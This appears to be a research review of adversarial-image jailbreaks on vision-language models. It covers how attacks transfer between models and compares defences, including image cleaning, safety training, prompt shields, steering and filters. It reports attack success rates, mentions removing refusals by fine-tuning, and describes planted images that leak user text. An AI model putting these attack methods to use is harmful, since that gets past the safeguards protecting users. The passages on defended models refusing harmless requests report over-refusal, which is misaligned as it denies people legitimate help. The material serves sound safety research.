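*Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues, 2024) reported a much larger test, with over 40 open-weight VLMs. Most came from Prismatic, a collection of models that combine different image encoders, language models and training data. The collection includes a reproduction of LLaVA-1.5. The researchers built 18 of the models themselves to include newer language models with safety training.

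They looked for an image $x$ that minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = -\sum_{m} \sum_{n} \log p_m(r_n \mid q_n, x)$$

where $q_n$ is a harmful request, $r_n$ is a harmful and useful answer to it, and $p_m$ is the probability that model $m$ gives that answer. Unlike Qi and colleagues' objective, this one includes the requests, and it can cover several models at once.

Claude 3 Opus rated the replies to new requests from 1 (safe) to 5 (harmful and useful to the person asking). The team converted these ratings to a scale from 0% to 100%, so a score of 50% doesn't mean that the model answered half the requests. The team also tried two standard safety classifiers, but the classifiers often disagreed with the team's own reading of the replies.

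The researchers first attacked 30 models one at a time. Every attack succeeded in fewer than 500 steps, whether or not the model's underlying language model had safety training. None of the images worked on any other model, even one with the same encoder or the same language model.

They then computed one image against eight models together, hoping it would have to exploit something the models had in common, and repeated this with two other groups of eight. Each image broke all eight models in its group and none outside it. Breaking eight models took about as many steps as breaking one, and continuing the search for much longer didn't make the images work on models outside the group.

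All the targets had public weights, so the study did not test commercial products. Schaeffer and colleagues do not rule out transferable attacks, and they say limited computing power kept them from trying more sophisticated methods.

### Exceptions for near-identical models

The team then looked for conditions that would make transfer easier. They used a set of VLMs that all started from the same encoder, the same 7-billion-parameter Vicuna and the same untrained connector. One of these had been trained for a single pass through LLaVA-1.5's data. The team computed an image on that model and tried it on the others.

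| Model tested | Score without attack | Score with the image |
|---|---|---|
| The attacked model | not given | about 87.5% |
| Same, with additional training data | about 15% | 40% to 60% |
| Same, with three passes through the data | about 30% | about 40% |
| Same, with the connector trained first on its own | not given | no transfer |

The image remained partly effective when the model was trained with additional data. Further training on the same data gradually weakened it, and little of the effect remained after three passes. Training the connector first, as the original LLaVA recipe does, removed the effect completely.

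Images computed on several near-identical models together transferred much better than images computed on one. The team computed an image on eight of the nine models and tested it on the ninth. The ninth model's score rose almost to the maximum, unless it was the model whose connector had been trained first, which still resisted the attack.

### Why images fail to transfer

Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that an attacker has too many degrees of freedom when computing an image. A typical text attack chooses 20 tokens from a vocabulary of at most 160,000, while their images had 512 by 512 pixels with three colour values each. The numbers of possible inputs are about

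$$160{,}000^{20} \approx 10^{104} \qquad \text{and} \qquad 256^{512 \times 512 \times 3} \approx 10^{1{,}900{,}000}$$

With so many possible images, the search can find one that exploits quirks specific to the models under attack. This would explain why eight models were no harder to break than one. It also suggests that restricting the image would improve transfer more than adding models to the group.

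Qi and colleagues' results give this conjecture some support. In four of their six transfer pairs, the image with the tightest pixel limit transferred best. But extra training data left the attack partly effective, while training the connector first stopped it. The number of possible images was the same in both cases, so it can't explain the difference. Schaeffer and colleagues infer from this contrast that the connector is critical.

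Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, developed that idea. They start with a model that turns an input $x$ into an internal vector $\phi(x)$ and computes its output as $w \cdot \phi(x)$. A second model can give the same output for every input while using different internal vectors:

$$\tilde{\phi}(x) = Q^{-1}\phi(x), \qquad \tilde{w} = Q^{\top} w$$

where $Q$ is any invertible matrix. A change to the input then has the same effect on both models. Adding a vector $\delta$ to the internal vector instead changes the first model's output by $w \cdot \delta$ and the second's by $w \cdot Q\delta$. If $Q$ is a random rotation, an attack that is optimal for the first model is as likely to push the second the wrong way as the right way. Its average strength is about $\sqrt{2/(\pi H)}$ of the original, where $H$ is the length of the vector. For the 4,096-number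 vectors in a 7-billion-parameter Vicuna, that is about 1.2%.

Gupta and colleagues argue that an image acts on a language model like a change to its internal vectors, because each connector translates images in its own way, whereas text reaches every model as words. The comparison is loose, since pixels are an input too, but two experiments support it. Across 100 ordinary images, no two VLMs had similar vectors just after the connector. When the researchers skipped the encoder and connector and computed vectors for the language model directly, the attack transferred. Nobody can do this by uploading a picture, but it suggests that the connector is the main obstacle to transfer.

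Some of the models were vulnerable to text computed on other models. The same team computed a string of text on two Prismatic VLMs at a time and tried it, without an image, on 14 others. Success ranged from 0% on some to 100% on others, and tended to be higher on models that shared a language model with the two used to compute the text.

### Later reports of transferable jailbreaks

Some reports of transfer depend on how the researchers count success. In early 2024, Niu and colleagues reported that images made on three versions of MiniGPT-4 also jailbroke LLaVA, InstructBLIP and other models. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that Niu's team counted any reply that didn't begin with a standard refusal phrase as a success, even nonsense, and gave no success rates without the attack. When Schaeffer's team gave LLaVA one of the study's example requests without any image, it wrote almost the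 same fake news article as in the study.

*FORCE* (Lin, Paren and colleagues, 2025) tested images made on the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5. An attempt counted as a success only if the reply contained no refusal phrase and the HarmBench classifier labelled it harmful. The table gives the results on 100 malicious instructions, first with one image per instruction and then with up to 100, where an instruction counted as a success if any of its images worked.

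| Target | One image | Up to 100 images |
|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP 7B | 55% | 92% |
| Idefics3 8B | 42% | 64% |
| LLaVA-1.6 7B | 26% | 69% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 4% | 11% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 11B | 1% | 2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3% | 10% |
| GPT-5 | 2% | 2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 2% |

The images mostly failed on the closed models. Across the study's three request sets, even 100 images succeeded on at most 3% of requests with GPT-5, 5% with Claude Sonnet 4 and 19% with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Lin and colleagues report an average improvement of 70% over a standard attack on these models, but on GPT-5 the success rate rose only from 1% to 2%, or one more request out of 100.

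The high rates at the top of the table are harder to interpret because the study gives no success rates for ordinary images. These models refuse less often to begin with, and 100 attempts give them many chances to comply. Lin and colleagues attribute the difference between the open models to how the models process images, but stronger safety training in Qwen2.5-VL and Llama 3.2 Vision could also explain it.

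Stronger evidence of transfer comes from Cui, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models*. They computed a single image on Qwen2-VL-7B and used it, with a fixed rewording of each request, on other models. A language model judged whether each reply satisfied the harmful request. They also ran the reworded requests without the image on four of the targets, which separates the effect of the picture from that of the wording. These are the results for the AdvBench requests:

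| Target | No attack | Rewording alone | Rewording and image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 1.9% | 10.4% | 71.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 0.0% | 0.4% | 35.8% |
| GLM-4.1V 9B | 2.1% | 2.1% | 30.0% |
| LLaVA-1.6 7B | 21.4% | 91.2% | 92.9% |

Nearly all of the effect on LLaVA-1.6 came from the wording. The image made a large difference on the other three models, including GLM-4.1V, which comes from a different developer than the model the image was computed on. A separate scoring tool, which rates how specific and convincing an answer is from 0 to 1, also gave higher averages under the attack, ranging from 0.19 for GLM-4.1V to 0.79 for LLaVA-1.6.

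This image transfers between models that are not nearly identical, which Schaeffer and colleagues could not achieve. In the same test, an older attack did not transfer, as they would have predicted. It succeeded on 70.0% of requests with the model it was computed on, but averaged 5.2% on five others, slightly less than with no attack.

Cui and colleagues' results also fit the degrees-of-freedom conjecture. When they removed their limits on the image, average success on the four targets in the table fell from 57.6% to 29.9%, while success on the attacked model fell only from 72.7% to 63.3%.

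The attack transferred only modestly to three small, inexpensive closed models. On a milder set of requests, its success rate rose from 26.0% to 38.8% for GPT-4.1 nano, from 28.0% to 42.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and from 6.0% to 16.0% for Claude 3 Haiku. These percentages imply about 50 requests per model, so the attack produced only five to seven more harmful answers from each.

*Seeing No Evil* (2026) tested images computed on Qwen-VL against three other models, with GPT-4 as the judge. It reports average success rates of 17.0% for GPT-4o, 29.6% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 34.8% for Gemini 1.5 Pro, compared with 5.9% to 11.6% for an earlier attack on the same models. Success on Gemini ranged from 11.4% to 58.7% depending on the set of requests. The transfer results don't include rates for ordinary images.

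The highest success rates on recent closed models come from *Jailbreak Connectivity* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), which reports 41.9% for GPT-5.6 and 47.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro on MM-SafetyBench questions, with GPT-6 judging whether each reply was harmful. FigStep reached 17.3% and 19.7% in the same test. However, the paper's method for attacking other models also uses each target's responses to earlier jailbreak images, so an attacker has to study the target first. Schaeffer and colleagues tested images made without any information from the target. *Jailbreak Connectivity* also does not compare its closed-model results with results for plain requests or ordinary pictures.

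In the same study, the attack succeeded more often on open targets, with rates of 70.0% on InternVL3.5-8B and 78.6% on Gemma 3 12B. Plain text requests succeeded about 5% of the time. The method again used the targets' responses. When the researchers removed either of the two kinds of guidance based on those responses, success fell to between 39.3% and 55.6%. They do not report removing both.

*FORCE* reached 66.1% and 74.6% on these two models in the same tests, even though it uses no information from the target. In Lin and colleagues' own tests on newer open models, it never exceeded 28.1%, even with 100 images. The two studies used different source models, targets, questions and judges, so it is unclear which difference matters most. If the higher figures hold up, they are stronger evidence against a broad reading of the 2024 result than Cui and colleagues' figures are.

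Zhang, Hu and colleagues also computed a single image to use with many requests. It succeeded on 34 of 40 new requests with Qwen3-VL-8B, the model they used to compute it, and on 22 of 40 with InternVL3.5-8B.

The later work shows that some computed images transfer between unrelated open models, so the failures in 2024 were partly due to the methods available then. It doesn't show that an image computed on LLaVA will usually jailbreak a leading closed model, and in the one study that tested this on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, the attack almost never worked.

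The success of attacks that people can read, such as text or scenes in a picture, also varies from model to model. *PHANTOM* (2026), which presents a dataset of ready-made attacks, tested the same samples on 15 models. IDEATOR's samples worked well on some, including GLM-4.6V, but were generally less reliable on others. Samples from BAP, which computes an image and text together, were more consistent, with success rates between 30% and 50%.

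### Images that change what a model sees

Some papers report much higher transfer to closed models because they measure something other than compliance with harmful requests. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) reports an average success rate of 66.7% on three versions of GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash. The attack alters one image in each of 1,000 pairs so that the model treats it as if it were the other, and the test measures similarity.

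*Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision-Language Pre-training Models via Surrogate-Specific Bias Correction* (2026) reports success rates of 67.7% on Claude 3.5 and 67.5% on GPT-4o. Here an attack succeeds if the model's caption no longer matches the picture closely enough, as measured by CLIP.

Such attacks could cause harm, for example by making a model misdescribe a product or a road sign, but a model that misidentifies an image may still refuse to help with a crime. Image encoders trained on similar pictures probably learn similar features, which would help an image that misleads one model mislead another. Weakening refusals also depends on how the language model responds to the connector's output, which differs more between models. The high success rates in these two papers therefore don't conflict with Schaeffer and colleagues' failures.

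### Fine-tuned copies of an open model

Transfer between near-identical models matters most to companies that build products on open-weight models. If a company runs the released weights unchanged, an attacker who knows or guesses which model it uses can compute an image on their own copy, and the image should work on the product unless the company has added other protections. This is a white-box attack even though the attacker has no access to the company's servers.

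Many companies fine-tune the model on their own data and keep the result private, but Schaeffer and colleagues' results suggest this offers only partial protection. Models trained on additional datasets still gave much more harmful answers when shown an image computed on a closely related model. Longer training weakened the attack more, but it involved extra passes over LLaVA-1.5's whole training set of hundreds of thousands of examples. Fine-tuning on a few thousand of a company's own examples would probably change the model much less, leaving it more vulnerable to the attack.

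Keeping the fine-tuned weights secret may not help much either if other versions of the same model are public. The image computed on eight near-identical models was almost as effective on the ninth, whose weights the researchers had not used, as a direct attack on it. Popular open models have many public fine-tuned versions, but it is unclear whether those are similar enough to one another for the same result, because the models in the experiment differed in only one detail of their training and the team had no exact definition of "highly similar".

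Gupta and colleagues found a similar pattern in text-only language models. They fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on three different datasets and saved versions along the way, which gave them 13 related models. They computed input vectors that jailbroke one version and tried them on others. The attack transferred consistently, often with the same success rate as on the version it was made for. It transferred even between versions trained on different datasets, and one of the three datasets was meant to improve safety. The internal vectors of any two versions had a cosine similarity above 0.9, compared with less than 0.05 for models developed independently.

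## Defences and who is able to apply them

A company that fine-tunes an open model privately can still be attacked with images computed on the public version, so it needs other defences. It can clean the picture before it reaches the model, train the model to refuse harmful requests with images, add safety instructions to the prompt, adjust the model's internal states while it runs, or filter requests and replies. Of these, only training changes the weights, so someone who downloads the model doesn't get the other defences.

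### Cleaning the image

An adversarial image depends on precise pixel values, and disturbing them can break the attack. Qi and colleagues tested this on MiniGPT-4 with DiffPure, a method that adds random noise to a picture and then has an image generator remove it. For a picture $x_0$ and noise $\eta$, the noisy version is

$$x_t = \sqrt{\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\eta$$

where a smaller $\alpha_t$ means more noise. The generator, Stable Diffusion, turns $x_t$ back into something that resembles the ordinary pictures in its training data. The noise should drown the attacker's pattern, and the generator has not learned to restore it.

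The table gives the share of toxic outputs on RealToxicityPrompts. With an ordinary picture and no attack, the share was 34.8%.

| Adversarial image | Not cleaned | Light noise | Medium noise | Heavy noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16/255 | 53.6% | 49.8% | 37.5% | 48.1% |
| 32/255 | 59.4% | 48.8% | 32.7% | 36.1% |
| 64/255 | 67.2% | 29.9% | 37.1% | 39.3% |
| Unconstrained | 66.0% | 33.8% | 32.8% | 31.0% |

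Cleaning the images reduced toxic outputs under the strongest attack from 67.2% to between 29.9% and 39.3%, close to the rate without an attack. The attack at 16/255 was the hardest to clean, although it was the weakest. Only medium noise brought the toxic output rate for all four attack images within three percentage points of the rate for the ordinary image, so a defender who tuned the noise on one attack could choose a poor level for another.

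At best, cleaning restores the model's normal behaviour, and MiniGPT-4 normally gave toxic outputs about a third of the time on this test. A harmful instruction written in large letters would probably survive cleaning, since the method is designed to preserve what a person can see.

Qi and colleagues also warn that DiffPure might fail against an adaptive attack, in which the attacker anticipates the cleaning step and searches for an image that still works after it. They considered training the model on adversarial images too, but judged that this would take too much computation for models of this size. Most such methods also assume that the attacker makes only small changes to a picture, but someone jailbreaking their own copy doesn't have to keep the changes small.

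### Safety training with images

Zong and colleagues built a training set called VLGuard from 2,000 images. Each of the 977 harmful images comes with one request and a reply that explains what is wrong with the image. Each of the 1,023 harmless images comes with two requests, one that the model should answer and one that it should refuse, so the model can't choose the right reply from the image alone. GPT-4 wrote the requests and replies.

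Fine-tuning the 7B LLaVA-1.5 on this set, plus 5,000 ordinary examples, took less than an hour on two A100s. FigStep's success rate fell from 90.4% to zero. The model went from answering 87.5% of harmful requests about harmless pictures to answering 0.9%. The training also worked on subjects it had not covered. In a smaller experiment without any privacy examples, the model still stopped answering the test's requests about privacy-violating pictures.

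Training on safety examples without images reduced the share of typed harmful instructions that the model answered from 6.5% to zero, but FigStep still succeeded 87.0% of the time. This supports the view that safety training on text alone does not protect against attacks that use images.

The main drawback is over-refusal. After training on VLGuard alone, the model answered only 41.6% of the harmless XSTest questions, down from 91.2%. Adding the 5,000 ordinary examples raised this to 80.8%. The problem appears worse when requests include images. Zhang, Feng and colleagues paired harmless but risky-sounding requests with a blank image, and the LLaVA-1.5 version trained with the VLGuard safety examples refused most of them, while the version trained without those examples refused few.

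Weng and colleagues applied VLGuard training to four models and used the HarmBench classifier to judge whether attacks succeeded. On LLaVA-1.5 and LLaVA-1.6, none of their eight attack settings succeeded even once. On the 7B MiniGPT-4, the strongest attack's success rate fell from 51% to 3%. Qwen-VL benefited much less, with FigStep's success rate falling only from 42% to 33%. They did not try VLGuard on InstructBLIP, which has no official fine-tuning scripts.

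Those results overstate the protection against someone who has the trained weights. For the attack from Qi and colleagues' study, Weng's team computed the images on a different model from the one under test. Zong and colleagues computed images on the safety-trained models themselves, with the tightest pixel budget of 16/255:

| LLaVA-1.5 7B version | Toxic outputs, ordinary image | Toxic outputs, adversarial image |
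|---|---|---|
| Original | 39.0% | 49.1% |
| VLGuard added to the original training | 19.3% | 41.5% |
| VLGuard training afterwards | 15.2% | 37.9% |

Under the attack, both safety-trained models were about as safe as the original model was without one. An automated black-box attack that rewrites its prompts succeeded on 62% of requests with the original model, but on only 20% and 34% with the two trained versions.

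### Safety instructions in the prompt

The least demanding defence is to add text to the prompt that tells the model to watch for harmful requests. A simple version called self-reminder adds almost no running time but does little against adversarial images. Wang, Wang and Zhang (2024), in *Steering Away from Harm*, found that it lowered the success rate of these images on MiniGPT-4 by only 7 to 11 percentage points, from starting rates between 44.6% and 53.6%.

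AdaShield uses a second language model to improve the instruction over several rounds. Its developers designed it for pictures with visible harmful content, and it works well on them. In Weng and colleagues' comparison, it reduced FigStep's average success rate across six models from 25.1% to 0.9%, and the rate for MM-SafetyBench's pictures from 22.2% to 2.0%.

AdaShield's effect on ordinary visual tasks depends on the model. On MM-Vet, which tests such tasks, LLaVA-1.5's score fell from 0.31 to 0.15 with AdaShield, while InstructBLIP's rose from 0.26 to 0.30. LLaVA-1.5 may be putting the safety instruction ahead of the user's question.

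### Steering internal states

A defender with the weights can also change the model's hidden states while it runs. Wei and colleagues built such a defence from their finding about the jailbreak-related shift. It compares the hidden state with and without the image and removes the shift only when it makes up a large enough part of the difference. Ordinary pictures rarely reach that threshold, so the defence seldom affects them. The comparison requires two extra passes over the input, which take little computation compared with generating a long reply.

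The next table shows their results for the 7B LLaVA-1.5. The attack columns use openly harmful requests with related pictures from two datasets. With the ECSO defence, the model checks its own reply and, if the reply seems unsafe, answers again from a written description of the picture. The blank-image correction from Liu, Shang and colleagues reverses the average effect of a blank image.

| Defence | Attack success, HADES | Attack success, RedTeam2K | MM-Vet score | ScienceQA score |
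|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.9% | 49.8% | 32.1 | 64.0 |
| AdaShield | 29.0% | 22.2% | 27.3 | 39.5 |
| ECSO | 31.6% | 28.6% | 30.1 | 57.8 |
| Blank-image correction | 74.5% | 51.0% | 15.3 | 45.2 |
| Removing the jailbreak-related shift | 12.4% | 21.9% | 31.6 | 64.0 |

Removing the shift gave the lowest attack success rate with almost no loss of usefulness, though on RedTeam2K it was only slightly better than AdaShield. It was less effective when the typed request was neutral and the harmful content was only in the image. On HADES requests of that type, it reduced the attack success rate from 67.0% to 35.3%. The defence does not protect against text-only jailbreaks.

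Wang and colleagues built a similar defence, ASTRA, from adversarial images. They computed 16 such images and hid random parts of each one to find the 15 image vectors that did most to make the model agree to harmful requests. The average difference in the hidden state with and without those vectors gives a harmful direction $v$. While the model writes its reply, ASTRA replaces each hidden state $h$ with

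$$h' = h - \alpha \cdot \max\left(\frac{(h-h_0)^{\top} v}{\lVert h-h_0\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}\,\lVert h\rVert,\; 0\right)\frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert}$$

where $h_0$ is the average hidden state over many inputs and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the correction. The fraction measures how closely the state points in the harmful direction. If it is zero or negative, nothing changes.

On MiniGPT-4, ASTRA reduced the success rate of adversarial images from 44.6–53.6% to 9.1–15.5%, depending on the pixel budget. It added less than a millisecond per token, and the model answered as many harmless XSTest questions as before. ASTRA was built without using pictures of harmful text, but it also reduced their success rate, from 43.8% to 11.3% on MiniGPT-4 but only from 38.8% to 33.8% on Qwen2-VL.

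The team then ran the adaptive test missing from the DiffPure study. They gave the attacker the weights, the harmful direction and all the settings, and computed new images against the defended model. Success on MiniGPT-4 rose only to between 13.6% and 24.6%, no higher than with an ordinary picture (24.6%). On LLaVA-1.5 it reached 30.0% to 34.6%, compared with more than 50% with no defence. The defence gave Qwen2-VL little protection against the adaptive attack, which succeeded 58.2% to 69.1% of the time. The standard attack had succeeded at most 18.2% of the time against the defended model, and the rate with no defence was 67.3% to 76.4%. Wang and colleagues describe the protection as robust in most cases, which fits MiniGPT-4 much better than Qwen2-VL.

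Wei and colleagues report that their defence also kept success rates low against an adaptive attack. They caution that the direction the defence uses can be misused, because pushing a refused request the opposite way along that direction often produces a harmful answer.

### Filters on requests and replies

A filter is a separate program that blocks a suspicious request before the model answers or a harmful reply before the user receives it. Some filters look for signs of tampering. JailGuard alters several copies of the input, for example by rotating the picture, and blocks the request if the model's replies differ too much. CIDER removes noise from the picture and measures how much this changes the similarity in meaning between the picture and the request.

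In Weng and colleagues' tests, CIDER cut the average success rate of unconstrained adversarial images from 39.8% to 2.8%, but at a budget of 64/255, 30.6% of attacks on the 13B MiniGPT-4 still succeeded. JailGuard was the least effective of the four defences they compared. It is also slow, because it needs nine replies to each request. Wang and colleagues found that it raised MiniGPT-4's time per token from 173 to 1,558 milliseconds.

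Both filters blocked many ordinary requests. These are the MM-Vet scores from Weng's team, where higher is better:

| Model | No defence | VLGuard | AdaShield | JailGuard | CIDER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| InstructBLIP | 0.26 | not tested | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| MiniGPT-4 7B | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.13 |
| MiniGPT-4 13B | 0.20 | not tested | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.16 |
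| Qwen-VL | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.29 |

JailGuard reduced MiniGPT-4's score by at least three quarters. A service could raise the blocking threshold, but it would then let more attacks through.

Other filters judge the content itself. Qi and colleagues considered commercial moderation tools, but noted that these have limited accuracy, often disagree and can wrongly block harmless text. *The VLLM Safety Paradox* (Guo, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) instead has an ordinary language model read each request first and pass it to the VLM only if it seems safe. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 let through 0.7% of the harmful requests in VLSafe, a dataset in which the typed text states the harm.

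This works only when the harm is in the text. On MM-SafetyBench's pictures of key phrases, the same filter let through 77.7% of requests. Giving it a written caption of each picture reduced that to 38.3%. Captions hardly helped the larger 70-billion-parameter version, which let through 87.6% of requests without them and 86.7% with them.

The filter's FigStep results look better, with as few as 2.8% of requests getting through, but they may not apply to the real attack. FigStep uses the same neutral typed prompt every time, so a filter given only that prompt should block nearly all requests or nearly none. The plain version of the filter blocked some and passed others, which suggests that it was given the original harmful questions.

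### Why simple defences score so well

Guo and colleagues point out that these results are paradoxical, because VLMs appear very easy to attack, yet simple defences bring attack success on the common benchmarks close to zero. VLGuard training reduced FigStep's success on the 13B LLaVA-1.5 from 92.9% to zero. AdaShield reduced attack success on MiniGPT-v2 from 95.7% to zero for FigStep and from 65.8% to zero on MM-SafetyBench.

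One of the researchers' two explanations is that the defended models refuse too much. The models often declined to describe harmless pictures. They also declined many questions from MM-SafetyBench that its creators had reworded to remove the harmful content, although some of those questions made no sense without their original picture, so declining was not always a mistake. The defences carried over to attack datasets they were not built for, but part of that success seems to come from refusing more of everything.

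The other explanation is that many studies count a reply as safe if it contains a stock refusal phrase. Guo and colleagues exploited this with a fake defence that told the model to answer each question and then add "I'm sorry". The measured success rate of the FigStep attack dropped almost to zero on all three models they tried. On MM-Vet, InternVL2 appeared to refuse every question, but its accuracy fell only slightly.

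They also compared phrase search with the classifier Llama-Guard, using Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of replies on which the two methods agree and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. Most of the values were near zero or negative. Kappa can also be low when nearly all replies fall into one category, as they do when an attack almost always fails, so the two methods may agree more often than these values suggest. Still, a near-zero success rate from one method alone is weak evidence.

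The common benchmarks therefore need harmless requests that resemble the harmful ones, and a judge that reads the whole answer. A general test such as MM-Vet is not a substitute, because few of its questions sound risky. LLaVA-1.5 kept its full MM-Vet score after VLGuard training, even though the same examples caused over-refusal in the blank-image test.

### Safety training and filters for later models

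The developers of MiniGPT-4, InstructBLIP and LLaVA did no safety training of their own. By contrast, according to *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), Google's open model Gemma 4 goes through the same safety evaluations as its closed Gemini models, and Google's safety teams took part in developing it. Google also commits to monitoring how people use the model. It can follow public uses, but people can run the model on a private computer without sending Google any data.

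Outside testing suggests that Gemma 4 is harder to jailbreak than its predecessors. In *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026), automated attacks succeeded 33.7% of the time on Gemma 3, 14.7 percentage points more than on Gemma 2, but only 12.3% of the time on Gemma 4. Gemma 3 was the first generation to accept images, and the study suggests that adding image input may have disrupted earlier safety training. This is only a hypothesis, since the generations also differ in other ways, and Gemma 4 did better even though it accepts images too. Its remaining weakness was concentrated in misinformation, where attacks succeeded 52.8% of the time.

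Developers also offer companion filters, separate models that check the main model's inputs and outputs. *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (2026) describes one from the chip company NVIDIA that reads images and text together. NVIDIA built it on the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3, partly because that model already had an image encoder and was small enough for services that need fast replies. The evaluation covers false alarms on harmless images and the delay the filter adds, the two problems that make JailGuard impractical. Meta and Alibaba have also released filters, Llama Guard 4 and Qwen3Guard, which Wei and colleagues used to help judge their results.

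A filter like NVIDIA's is itself a VLM built on public weights. An attacker who obtained the filter could try to compute an image that both gets past it and jailbreaks the main model. That would probably be harder than attacking one model.

### Hosted services and downloaded copies

A company that hosts a model receives every request on its own servers, so it can clean each picture, add its own instructions, filter inputs and outputs, and replace the model for all users at once. A company that builds its product on LLaVA can do all of this, so a product that uses an open-weight model can still be protected. The company can also steer the model's internal states, which customers of a closed model cannot access.

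Someone who downloads the model decides which of these protections to run. As Qi and colleagues note, image cleaning and filters give online services some protection but don't protect against a person who runs the model offline to misuse it. The same applies to safety prompts and steering. Leaving them out takes no skill, because the weights work without them. A developer can publish a safer version later but can't recall copies that people have already downloaded.

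Safety training is the exception, but its effectiveness depends on how much effort the user makes. It works against someone who types a harmful request or tries a FigStep picture, but is much weaker against someone who computes an adversarial image, as tests of the VLGuard-trained versions of LLaVA-1.5 showed.

A user can also remove a model's refusals by fine-tuning it, which Guo and colleagues list among the standard white-box attacks on language models. Zong and colleagues cite earlier work in which fine-tuning on even a small amount of text could weaken a language model's refusals. Fine-tuning can also weaken refusals by accident, as it did when Lee, Kim and colleagues trained LLaMA-2-Chat on LLaVA's data. Adding refusals to LLaVA-1.5 took less than an hour on two graphics processors, and removing them probably takes no longer. None of these studies tested such fine-tuning on a VLM with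 safety training on images, so it is unclear whether the training in newer models is harder to undo.

Some attacks harm the person running a local copy of the model. Bailey and colleagues, for example, used planted images to make LLaVA leak the user's text. People at risk from such attacks have good reason to keep the model's defences on, so a filter included in the standard installation and turned on by default could protect them, even though anyone could still remove it.

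## What attack papers have released

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without its defences. This makes the model easier to misuse but also easier to study, and most research on MiniGPT-4, InstructBLIP and LLaVA depends on that access. The researchers have published much of their material, including attack code, test questions and new models. For some later papers, mostly on commercial chatbots, researchers withheld part of the material.

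### What open weights give a researcher

As long as someone keeps a downloaded model's weights, a second team can test the same input on them years later, but a company can change a hosted model at any time. *Unvalidated Trust* (Schwarz, 2025), a study of weaknesses in text chatbots, presents its results on commercial models only as a snapshot of three weeks in August and September 2025.

The same weights can produce different replies, because models usually pick each word partly at random. Schaeffer and colleagues saw their harmfulness scores vary by about ten points in either direction for this reason alone. Researchers running a model on their own machine can also make the random choices repeatable, which hosted services don't always allow.

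In *VisInject*, Liu and Lao (2026) computed images meant to make four small open-weight models insert a chosen phrase into their replies, and used a hosted DeepSeek model to judge the results. The service had no setting to fix the random seed, so a second run of the judge would match the first only to within about 5%. Liu and Lao therefore published the judge's 4,475 stored answers, from which anyone can recompute the paper's figures on a laptop in about 30 seconds. They also uploaded one image to ChatGPT, where the attack failed against GPT-4o, but they didn't keep the transcript and acknowledge that nobody can check this result from the published files.

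Weights also let researchers calculate gradients and record hidden states. Researchers needed gradients to make the adversarial images of 2023 and hidden states to explain later why images weaken refusals.

Open weights also let researchers make altered copies of a model. Schaeffer and colleagues' transfer tests, for example, relied on models that differed in just one detail of their training. Customers of a closed service can't normally get such models.

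Nobody can revoke a downloaded model. A researcher who sends thousands of harmful requests to a commercial service risks losing the account, and the service's model may refuse the requests. For *ADVERSA*, Owiredu-Ashley (2026) wanted a language model that would write jailbreak attempts against other chatbots. GPT-4 refused about 85% of the requests, so Owiredu-Ashley instead fine-tuned Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1, with 70 billion parameters, which took about ten hours on one A100 GPU. People with worse intentions can fine-tune open-weight models in the same way.

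### Building on an earlier release

Qi and colleagues published the code for their 2023 attack and their 40 harmful instructions. A year later, Wang and colleagues reused the instructions and 66 insults from the same study in their work on ASTRA, a defence that removes a harmful direction from a model's hidden states.

They did not need Qi and colleagues' finished images, since the models' weights let them compute new ones. The defence worked well on the kind of attack that it came from. These are the toxicity scores for MiniGPT-4, where an ordinary picture with no defence scored 30.7%:

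| Adversarial image | No defence | ASTRA |
|---|---|---|
| 16/255 | 39.7% | 11.3% |
| 32/255 | 48.5% | 8.8% |
| 64/255 | 54.7% | 4.5% |
| Unconstrained | 52.1% | 4.5% |

The test somewhat favours ASTRA because Wang and colleagues built a separate version for each row, using images with the same pixel budget. They also published their code, so others can test the defence under harder conditions.

New attacks drew on the same 2023 study, including Guan and colleagues' attack without gradients and the one from FIU.

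Released code also lets others check a paper's claims. Schaeffer and colleagues write that some papers on image attacks describe their own methods incorrectly, and that people discover the errors only by reading the code. Their doubts about Niu and colleagues' transferable jailbreaks are based partly on reading the released code.

*VisInject* starts with the universal attack that Rahmatullaev and colleagues published in 2025. Liu and Lao passed that attack's images through AnyAttack, a network with public weights that turns an image into a faint pattern that can be added to any photograph. They then collected 6,615 pairs of replies, one to the clean photograph and one to the altered version. The replies differed in 66.4% of pairs, but only 50 pairs (0.76%) contained any trace of the attacker's chosen content, and only two contained the chosen phrase almost word for word.

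Liu and Lao take this as a warning about the success rates of 60% to 80% in earlier papers, which they think don't separate disrupting a reply from controlling it. The criticism fits some studies less well than others, because many of those rates measure whether a model answers a harmful request, not whether an attack can insert a phrase. The AnyAttack step also blurs the target phrase, as the paper acknowledges, so the low rate applies to the combined method, not to the original attack.

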